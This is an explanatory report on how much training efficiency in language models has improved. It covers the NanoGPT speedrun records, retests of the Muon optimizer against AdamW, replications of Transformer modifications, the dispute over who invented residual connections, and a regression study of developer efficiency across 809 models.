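| 5 | October 2024 | Newer activation function, normalization and initialization | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47 |
| 9 | November 2024 | Extra skip connections, limits on output scores | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 1.32 |
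| 12 | November 2024 | Longer sequences with selective attention | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43 |
| 92 | 2026 | Large look-up table, new optimizer, fewer layers | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.69 |
| 93 | October 2026 | Hints from a table of word sequences | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 5.95 |

These six records account for about 60% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. Most of the others were tiny improvements. The typical record between numbers 22 and 91 cut the time by about 1%, and only two of those 70 cut it by more than 5%. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a similarly skewed distribution in a parallel contest with a 350-million-parameter model.

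### How three records saved time

Before record 12, the program cut the training text into pieces of 1,024 tokens, so the network had almost no context for predicting the tokens near the start of each piece. Braden Koszarsky replaced these pieces with sequences of about 64,000 tokens. Ordinary attention would take far too much computation at that length, but FlexAttention, then a new tool in PyTorch, let him choose which tokens each position could attend to and skip most of the other comparisons. Training time fell by 30%. The research organization METR (2026) considers this change a fairly shallow contribution because the difficult work was in FlexAttention.

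Record 62 cut the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds by adding a table of token pairs. A fixed formula turns the current token and the previous one into a row number. The model adds the numbers in that row to the signal in each layer, and training adjusts the table along with the rest of the network. A pair of tokens often gives a good idea of what comes next, and looking it up takes almost no arithmetic. Record 92 used a much larger table, with 84.6 million rows for longer sequences of tokens. This is allowed because the contest limits only the parameters active for each token.

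Brunborg extended the idea in record 93. He used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training data. During training and testing, the program looks up the most recent tokens and gives the network the most common continuations as hints. The network learns how much weight to give them.

The hints work best on text that appears elsewhere almost word for word. On several such passages, including one from *Moby-Dick*, a network without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's had 0.03 to 0.19. But most of the total gain came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes. Because the target is an average loss of 3.28, a low loss on some tokens allows a higher loss on the rest. For example, if hints lowered the loss to 0.1 on a tenth of the tokens, the network could reach the target with a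 loss of 3.63 on the others, and training could stop much earlier.

This record also weakens the contest's main advantage as a measurement. Brunborg's table summarizes 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the network trained on in early 2025. His gain therefore comes partly from more text and partly from a better recipe.

### Which kinds of change helped most

Gundlach asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to assign each record to one category, such as architecture or optimizer. Architecture contributed the most. He spot-checked the results and found them fair, but calls the process inherently subjective, partly because many records combine several changes.

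*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the contest's improvements, also classifies them, with a similar result for the early records. The table combines its categories with the record times up to record 10.

| Category | Records | Combined speedup | Share on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | 5, 8, 9 | 2.15 | 43.6% |
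| Embeddings | 2 | 1.43 | 20.5% |
| Optimizer | 3, 4 | 1.41 | 19.5% |
| Software, parallelization and number formats | 6, 7, 10 | 1.33 | 16.3% |

The shares depend on how each record is labeled. Record 2, for example, counts as an embedding change because of its position encoding, but it also included a better learning rate.

### Fewer operations or faster operations

A run can get faster by doing fewer operations or by doing more of them per second. Gundlach used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to estimate the training compute of each record. He found that nearly all the speedup between 2024 and 2026 came from using fewer operations, and that everything else made runs only about 1.1 times faster.

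Jordan's figures up to early 2025 support this. Training time had fallen 15-fold, from 45 to 3 minutes, and the number of training tokens had fallen 13.7-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. If each token took the same amount of computation, the remaining factor of 1.1 came from faster processing.

Engineering contributed more than Gundlach's factor of 1.1. The software, parallelization and number-format records in the table above alone gave a combined speedup of 1.33. Gundlach's factor is a net figure, and it is probably lower because other improvements slowed the hardware down. Record 3, for example, introduced the Muon optimizer, which needed extra calculations at each step, and record 6 spread those calculations across the eight chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for 16 changes made in 2025, and engineering accounts for 9 of the 28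 seconds saved.

The contest also began with software that was already fast. Gundlach estimates that better use of the hardware gave a further 2.25-fold gain from 2019 to 2024, though the inputs are so uncertain that the true gain could be negligible. According to METR, Parker Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707-fold on fixed hardware since 2019, with reductions in the number of operations contributing a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That leaves a factor of roughly 17 to 26 for faster processing. The two analyses agree on the savings in operations, but their estimates of the gain from faster processing differ about tenfold.

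### The rate of 1.6-fold a year

Gundlach's main estimate is that the compute needed fell 1.6-fold a year. The contest itself moved faster: METR counts a 31-fold speedup between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year. Because the contest started from a reproduction of GPT-2, a 2019 model, Gundlach spreads a gain of about this size over the seven years from 2019.

The origins of the improvements mostly justify this. METR classified the first 77 records by where their main idea came from.

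| Source of the idea | Combined speedup | Share on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 | 14% |

For example, contestants borrowed rotary position encoding and took limits on output scores from Google's Gemma 2 model. Among the first 20 records, only Muon was a new invention. About a third of the next 57 were inventions, but together they gave only about a 1.3-fold speedup.

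The yearly rate is sensitive to a few large records. The same seven-year calculation gives 1.8-fold a year using training time up to record 92, and 2.4-fold with record 93 included.

Gundlach also compares the speedrun rate with his earlier experiments on Transformers and LSTMs, which imply a gain of 1.58-fold a year between 2012 and 2023 at a similar compute budget. The annual rates are similar, but the estimates differ for 2019 to 2023, the only years both cover, when the experiments give a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun rate gives 6.77-fold. Patel and Han's figure for recipes alone was only 1.24-fold a year, but it comes from benchmark scores and general-purpose recipes, while the speedrun includes every trick that helps one small model reach one target.

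### Who set the records

By March 2026, METR had counted 36 contributors. METR did not divide the gains among them, but the log lists the people behind each record. The table covers the log's first 21 records, up to January 2025, and divides each record's speedup equally among the people listed. It leaves out the starting program.

| Contributor | Records | Share of speedup on a logarithmic scale |
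| --- | --- | --- |
| Keller Jordan | 9 | 44% |
| Braden Koszarsky | 3 | 17% |
| Grad62304977 (a pseudonym) | 4 | 14% |
| You Jiacheng | 5 | 9% |
| Six others | 7 (some shared) | 16% |

Three of the ten people account for three quarters of the speedup. This exaggerates the differences in skill, because Jordan contributed to every record from 2 to 10, when large improvements were still easy to find. Koszarsky's share comes mostly from record 12. The count also leaves out the researchers who invented the borrowed methods.

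The speedrun benefits many more people than those credited with the improvements. Anyone can copy the code, and at the $24 an hour that Karpathy paid for a similar machine, a three-minute run costs about $1.20. According to the statement that Willison reproduces, many of the improvements in Karpathy's nanochat came from the speedrun. The developers of large models such as Kimi K2 have also adopted Muon.

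Finding an improvement costs more than a single run, however. Contestants need many runs to test an idea, and the log contains only successful attempts.

### Records by AI agents

METR lists four records up to March 2026 that are credited in the log to an AI agent and a human working together. The times come from Brunborg's list.

| Record | Agent | Change | Time before | Time after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
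| 32 | Hiverge | Communication between chips, skip connections | 159.4 s | 157.5 s |
| 60 | Locus | Faster code for calculating the loss | 106.9 s | 105.9 s |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient use of memory | 92.1 s | 91.7 s |
| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate, shorter sequences early on | 91.0 s | 89.8 s |

*Aster* (2026) reports a larger saving, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. By the time Aster's change entered the record list, others had brought the time down to 92.1 seconds.

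These four records make up 9% of records 32 to 77 but only about 6% of the speedup, so their gains were slightly smaller than average. METR rates all four as shallow to moderate but points out that most recent human records were no deeper. While working on record 72, Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

AI agents have since done more work on a separate track, which counts training steps instead of time and fixes everything except the optimizer, initialization and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs that Claude Code and Codex made over two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they could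 not improve on the baseline when Prime Intellect required them to find new ideas.

Later that year, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reported 153 runs by 18 models. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, getting down to 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after almost nine days. This closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The published percentages imply that the record had fallen to about 2,600 steps by then.

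### Limits of a small model and a fixed target

A method can set a record only if it helps a network with 124 million parameters. An invention like the Transformer would set no record if its advantage appeared only with much more compute. Gundlach finds no strongly scale-dependent improvement among the records, as one would expect from a contest that selects for small-scale gains.

Jordan accepts that some other methods are unlikely to work in larger models, particularly those that restrict the network. An example is softcapping, which keeps the network's output scores within a fixed range. Narrowing that range from ±30 to ±15 cut training time by about 5% and set record 18.

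Jordan's test on a larger model suggests that many of the early gains carry over. He scaled up the October 2024 program to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the HellaSwag score of the largest GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. This made it about 2.5 times less expensive than Karpathy's version, whereas at the original size it was about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. The comparison is rough because the larger run used a different test, and it doesn't cover any of the later records.

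Some improvements also exploit the test itself. Record 91 ruled out impossible next tokens during the final evaluation, and others let the network use more context in that evaluation than in training. The rules allow this because they require only a valid probability for the held-out text, but such tricks reveal little about how to train a better model. As runs get shorter, fixed overhead such as loading data also takes up a growing share of the time. Gundlach therefore recommends tracking operations and training tokens instead of seconds.

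## Improvements re-examined after publication: optimizers, Transformer variants and residual connections

Published gains often shrink when other researchers repeat the comparison. The inventor of a new method usually chooses and tunes the baseline too, whereas contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have to beat a record that others have already tuned. The clearest example is optimizers, several of which were claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. A retest that carefully tuned both AdamW and its challengers found a speedup of at most 1.4-fold.

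### How AdamW and Muon work

At each training step, the program calculates a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). It then updates the parameter w:

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes step sizes similar for parameters with large and small gradients. The last term is weight decay, with strength λ.

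AdamW treats every parameter separately, although most parameters in a Transformer belong to matrices. Muon, which Keller Jordan developed in the speedrun, updates each matrix as a whole:

1. It keeps a running average M of the matrix's gradients.
2. It treats M as a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength. In matrix notation, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths.
3. It sets all the strengths to roughly 1, which leaves approximately UVᵀ.
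4. It multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the matrix.

Calculating the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon rescales M and applies the formula X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each application turns a strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. Strengths of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 end up at about 0.77, 0.71 and 0.70, so a fiftyfold difference almost disappears. Directions that are weak in the gradient then change the matrix nearly as much as the dominant ones. Developers still use AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and parameters that are not matrices.

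### From twofold to 1.1-fold

In *Muon* (2024), Jordan, Jin and colleagues reported that models trained with the Muon optimizer learned over 30% more from each token for less than 3% extra time. Muon improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35. Later estimates varied widely. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reported that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of at most 1.18 times. Another paper with the short title *Muon* (2025) reported that the optimizer needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute, a gain of about two times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still repeats the twofold figure.

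In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list ten optimizers with published speedups over AdamW, eight of them twofold. They suspected that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Several copied their settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

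Their own test covered AdamW and ten alternatives. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data, then fitted a formula to predict the best settings for larger models. To measure each alternative's speedup, they estimated how much data AdamW would need to reach the same final loss at the same model size.

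| Model size | Speedup of Muon and the best similar optimizers |
| --- | --- |
| 130 million parameters | up to 1.4 |
| 300 to 520 million | about 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated, Muon only) | slightly worse than AdamW |

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon no longer improved benchmark scores, averaging 67.0 to AdamW's 67.2. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but when a method's advantage shrinks with scale, as Muon's did, a gain measured on a small model would overstate the method's value to a large developer.

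The decline is less certain than it appears in the table. Wen and colleagues did not fully tune the 1.2-billion-parameter models, and they checked their formula for choosing settings at that size only for AdamW, where it came within 0.003 of the best loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, an error of that size in Muon's settings would be worth about 5% of the training data in their longest runs, or half of a 10% advantage. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the advantage stays steady if developers use a suitable method to carry settings from small models to large ones.

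The gain also depends on the amount of data and the batch size. At a fixed model size, Muon's speedup grew with more training data, although another optimizer, SOAP, overtook Muon in the longest runs. A parallel study, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), found that Muon did worse than two improved variants of AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to batch size. The most careful tuning in that study used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while their own batches had at least 400,000.

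### Evidence from large training runs

Developers of large models have adopted Muon despite the smaller gain in the retest. NVIDIA reports that it was used to train two leading open models, Kimi K2 and GLM-5, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds DeepSeek-V4. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, had earlier used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Adoption shows that these companies found Muon worth using, but not how much compute it saved them.

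Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) compared the two optimizers in training runs at NVIDIA in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. Both were mixture-of-experts models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters active per token, respectively. Each run took around 5 × 10²² FLOP, over 30 times as much as the largest run by Wen and colleagues.

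| Test | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon with doubled batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Khona and colleagues conclude that Muon consistently matches or beats AdamW, but their 72-billion-parameter model did worse at mathematics with Muon than with AdamW. At that size, only the Muon run increased its batch size gradually at the start. The researchers also matched the size of the two optimizers' updates instead of tuning each learning rate separately, so the comparison doesn't meet the standard that Wen and colleagues set.

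Muon's advantage over AdamW is clearest with large batches. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, but beyond some size AdamW uses data less efficiently. Muon still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Its value therefore depends on how many chips a developer wants to use at once. A company with a huge cluster may save weeks of training time, while a small research group can use smaller batches and lose little by keeping AdamW.

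These results do not necessarily contradict the small gain at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues tuned the batch size for AdamW, so they could avoid the large batches at which it performs badly. NVIDIA also trained its models on far more data per active parameter than Chinchilla's rule recommends, and Muon's advantage tends to grow with more data.

### Newer retests on small models

Researchers have since tested Muon under tighter controls, though only on small models. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 candidate settings each for Muon and AdamW. They then trained five pairs of models on each of four tasks, two in language and two in image recognition. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when both optimizers used the same data.

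The result changed when the optimizers had equal training time. Muon was still better on images, but AdamW's average loss over training was 3% to 7% lower on language. Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of the training time because the models were tiny and the code was not optimized for speed. In larger models, good software can keep this overhead below 10%, according to Wen and colleagues.

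Limited tuning also hurt Muon more than AdamW. With one setting chosen at random from the 23, Muon was on average 13.7% worse than its best result, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten settings to choose from, both were within 1% of their best results. A group that can do only a few trial runs may therefore get less from Muon than a company that can tune it properly.

*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) also tuned the learning rates for both Muon and AdamW, this time for a small mixture-of-experts model. Muon reached a loss of 3.300 and AdamW reached 3.386.

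The same problem affects proposed improvements to Muon. One of them weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. When Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, compared it with ordinary Muon using the same settings for both, it appeared to save a factor of 1.52 in compute. After she tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both versions, the factor was only 1.03. The shared weight decay had been too strong for both versions, but it hurt ordinary Muon more.

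The small remaining advantage was consistent across four repeated runs. It grew from about 10% to 21% of the untuned advantage as model size increased eightfold. But the larger sizes had only one run per setting, and the biggest model used just 15 million parameters per token.

### Earlier retests of LSTMs and Transformers

Unequal tuning had already misled researchers before the Transformer. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs, the recurrent highway network and a design found by automated architecture search. An automatic tuner tried up to thousands of combinations of settings for each model, including the learning rate and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

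The table gives perplexities for models with about 24 million parameters. The earlier LSTM had slightly more, at 28 million.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier result | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network tied, and the design from automated search did slightly worse. Melis and colleagues think the newer designs improved less because their inventors had already tuned them more thoroughly. Such tuning is nearly unavoidable when developing a model. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached a similar result with a plain LSTM.

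A fair comparison can also confirm a new architecture's advantage rather than discredit it. When Gundlach and colleagues later put equal effort into tuning LSTMs and Transformers, they still found a large advantage for the Transformer.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one codebase. The baseline had 223 million parameters and used the same training settings as nearly all the variants. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve on the baseline.

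Some of the helpful changes were small, such as the SwiGLU activation function, which lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Others added parameters or made the model slower. The rest came from researchers who had worked in the same codebase, so their methods may have suited its details. Faulty reimplementation probably doesn't explain the failures, because Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

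Keeping the settings fixed may have put the new methods at a disadvantage. Fedus and colleagues argue that a really useful change should work without special tuning, but Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings. Fedus and colleagues did tune one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, but only 2 of 25 new configurations helped. The better one closed about 60% of the gap to the ordinary Transformer, but it did so by cutting the repetitions from 16 to 2, which removed most of the repetition that made the design distinctive.

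Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, with 19 newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Only two changes gave improvements that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. One, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change either, so some of the changes that failed might work with different settings.

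The results also show that judging a change by its loss alone can be misleading. Replacing the usual attention weights with a simpler function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

### Why first measurements are often too high

A baseline can be weak by accident. Liu and colleagues, who developed the optimizer Sophia, tuned AdamW's learning rate before claiming a twofold speedup over it. But according to Wen and colleagues, Sophia's code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low. With fully shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models below 500 million parameters.

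When researchers make several changes at once, the overall gain does not show how much each change contributed. Moonshot, for example, added weight decay and adjusted the update size for each parameter matrix when it scaled up Muon, as *MuonAll* (2025) describes. Xin's experiment shows how much weight decay alone can affect a comparison.

Reporting only successful experiments exaggerates gains even if every experiment is fair. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, repeated baseline runs had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. If researchers tried 19 useless changes with this much random variation, the best would appear to gain about 0.4 points on average, and a paper describing only that change would look convincing. Stopping a comparison early can also mislead researchers. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls near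 the end of training.

Jordan's response to these problems, as quoted by varunneal, is "I only trust speedruns". Speedruns make weak baselines less likely, but the Muon retests show that a real gain at one size can be much smaller at another.

### Who invented residual connections

Later examination can also change who gets credit. With residual connections, a layer that receives x produces x + F(x) instead of F(x). Many researchers associate them with ResNet, which Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2015. In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025), a co-inventor of the LSTM, points out that the ResNet paper is the most cited scientific article of this century. He traces the idea to earlier work by his own students and colleagues.

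Residual connections address a problem in networks with many layers. During training, an error signal travels backwards through the network to adjust the parameters, and each layer rescales it. If every layer multiplied the signal by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it would remain after 100 layers. Sepp Hochreiter described this problem in his 1991 thesis on recurrent networks, where the signal travels back through many time steps. He solved it by connecting a unit to itself with a weight of exactly 1, which leaves the signal unchanged. He and Schmidhuber later used this idea in the LSTM's memory.

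Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, adapted the LSTM's approach to networks without recurrence. Each layer of their highway network computes

y = T(x) × F(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x

where T is a learned gate with values between 0 and 1. If T is close to 0, the input passes through almost unchanged. They could train highway networks with hundreds of layers using simple gradient descent. ResNet appeared later the same year without the gates.

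Schmidhuber regards ResNet as a version of the highway network. Similarly, *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, presents ResNet as a highway network with simpler connections, and *Residual neural network* on Kris Yotam's wiki calls it equivalent to one with open gates. This equivalence requires separate gates for x and F(x), both fixed at 1. In the formula above, the two weights always add up to 1, so no value of T produces a ResNet layer, and removing the gates was a real change even though the designs are very close.

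Those who defend ResNet's importance emphasize its results. IEEE's *Residual neural networks* credits it with solving the degradation problem, in which adding layers made networks less accurate even without overfitting. FAU's *Lecture Notes in Deep Learning* highlights its 152 layers and near-human performance on ImageNet. akmaier's reply to Schmidhuber in *Five Months in Munich* accepts that Hochreiter's diagnosis and solution were foundational but stresses the decades of work that made such ideas usable at scale.

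Another objection is that Hochreiter wanted recurrent networks to remember information for longer, not to build networks with many layers. This weakens his claim to ResNet's specific design, but the mathematical problem is the same, because a recurrent network that runs for 100 steps behaves like a 100-layer network with shared parameters. Lang and Witbrock used shortcut connections even earlier, in 1988, though theirs had learned weights and did not simply copy the input.

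Much of the dispute comes from using different criteria for credit. The same criteria also divide the credit for Muon.

| Criterion | Residual connections | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First statement of the main idea | Hochreiter, 1991 | Earlier researchers on spectral descent and Shampoo |
| First working version of the method | Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015 | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 |
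| First prominent use at scale | He and colleagues, 2015 | Moonshot AI, 2025 |

The first working version in the table means a very deep network without recurrence. If recurrent networks count, the LSTM came first.

Muon's update also has a clear predecessor. Khona and colleagues show that Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, produces exactly UVᵀ when it doesn't average over past steps. METR counted Muon as an invention of the speedrun, which is reasonable for the working method but not for the underlying mathematics.

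How much a group sped up progress depends on how much later someone else would have made the same advance, which none of these criteria measures. Highway networks and ResNet appeared within months of each other, so without one of the two groups, networks with over 100 layers would probably have arrived only slightly later.

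## Differences between developers: a study of 809 language models

A developer's overall efficiency is hard to judge from a single invention, because every large model combines many methods, most of them borrowed. Mertens and colleagues estimated overall efficiency from the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that some developers needed far less compute than others to reach the same score, but growth in compute accounted for most of the progress of the best models. The evidence that developers differ in efficiency is fairly good, but the size of the differences is uncertain. The finding about the best models depends on the training compute figures for a few models, and at least one of those figures looks wrong.

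### From a coefficient to a compute factor

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0. For a model with score y and training compute c, the regression is

ln(y/(1−y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

All models from the same period share the effect δ, and all models from the same developer share the effect ν. The residual ε is what remains for each individual model. Each of the three periods lasts nine months to a year. Ten major developers have their own effects, and the rest fall into three groups according to how much compute they typically use. The first period and the group of small developers serve as baselines, with effects of zero.

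The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times more compute would take a model from a score of 30% to about 49%. Any other effect can be converted into the factor M by which compute would have to grow to raise the log-odds equally:

β × log₁₀(M × c) = β × log₁₀(c) + ν, so M = 10^(ν/β)

Applying the same formula to δ, which is 0.692 in the last period, gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. Matching a typical model of late 2024 would therefore have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023. This reduction in required compute is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from perplexity.

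However, the regression shows no shared progress after about the start of 2024, because the coefficient for the middle period, 0.702, is slightly higher than the one for the last period. When Mertens and colleagues limited the analysis to the ten major developers, the shared gain fell to about 2.2-fold and was no longer statistically significant.

### Which developers were more efficient

The compute factors below follow from the published coefficients. Each compares a developer with the small developers in the baseline group.

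| Developer | Coefficient | Standard error | Compute factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |

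The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not statistically significant. OpenAI's standard error is so large that its compute factor could be anywhere from 0.2 to 550.

The small standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia are probably misleading. Mertens and colleagues clustered the errors by developer, but the regression fits each developer's effect so that the residuals for that developer's models average zero. As a result, the clustered error mostly reflects uncertainty about the slope and the baseline. It is higher for developers whose models are much larger than the baseline models, and it barely captures how much Microsoft's effect might have changed if the company had released different models.

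Mertens and colleagues call these effects "secret sauce", which they define broadly enough to include good datasets, teacher models and engineering skill. A large effect doesn't show that the methods were secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, have publicly described much of their work. A competitor may also know how a method works but lack the data or staff to use it well.

Models from the same developer also differ a lot. Among the ten major developers, the model at the 90th percentile of the residuals used compute 41 times more efficiently than the one at the 10th. The gap is about 1.27 in log-odds, the difference between scores of 30% and 60%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the efficiency gap was 186 times.

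Some of this spread must come from specialization, since a model fine-tuned for programming may do badly on general knowledge. Some comes from developers' progress over two and a half years, because ν is fixed and any later improvement is counted in the residual. Fine-tuning is another likely cause. About 770 of the models on the study's main leaderboard are versions of 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues usually gave each version the token count of its base, so two versions can have the same recorded compute and very different scores. The 41-fold figure is better read as a measure of how unpredictable a single release is than of how much one company's pre-training efficiency can vary.

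### Differences between models and progress over time

Mertens and colleagues first used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, the developer 14% and the release period about 7%, which leaves 47% unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation, and 36% is unexplained.

These shares depend on how much the models differ in each factor, so they don't measure how much each cause contributed to progress. The release period explains only 7% of the variation, even though efficiency rose 7.5-fold, because the models differ far more in compute than in age. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, a difference of about 2.5 in log-odds, compared with 0.7 for the shared efficiency gain. If developers had released only mid-sized models,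 compute's share would have been smaller without any change in methods. Splitting the major developers' models into a larger and a smaller half had this effect because compute varied less within each half, and the developer's share rose as high as 34%.

Mertens and colleagues studied progress by comparing the best model in the first period with the best in the last, and the first model to reach a score of 15% with the smallest later one from a major developer.

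| Change in log-odds from | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Scores | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

In the first pair, compute grew about 5,000-fold, more than enough to produce the whole improvement, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which cancelled the other gains. In the second pair, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, and shared progress and the developer contributed about equally. Including small developers makes the reduction in compute almost 8,000-fold.

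In the study's best-known figures, compute accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of GPT-4.5. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) summarizes them as 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Unlike the changes in the table, these figures are shares of a level of performance, so they depend on the amount of compute at which counting starts. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if counting starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but starting at 10²² FLOP would give 52% and 81%. Zero compute can't be the starting point because its logarithm is minus infinity, so the choice is arbitrary.

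### How much compute the best models used

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of its parameters and tokens, which implies 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and they acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. That figure is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running at full theoretical speed for 165 days would perform only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An Epoch AI researcher estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs.

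A separate list from Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 just 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Epoch AI inferred the compute of many closed models on that list from their benchmark scores, so using such figures in this regression would assume the relationship it is supposed to estimate.

Starting the comparison from Llama 2 also exaggerates the growth in compute, because it includes a jump that OpenAI had already made. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the first period, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B.

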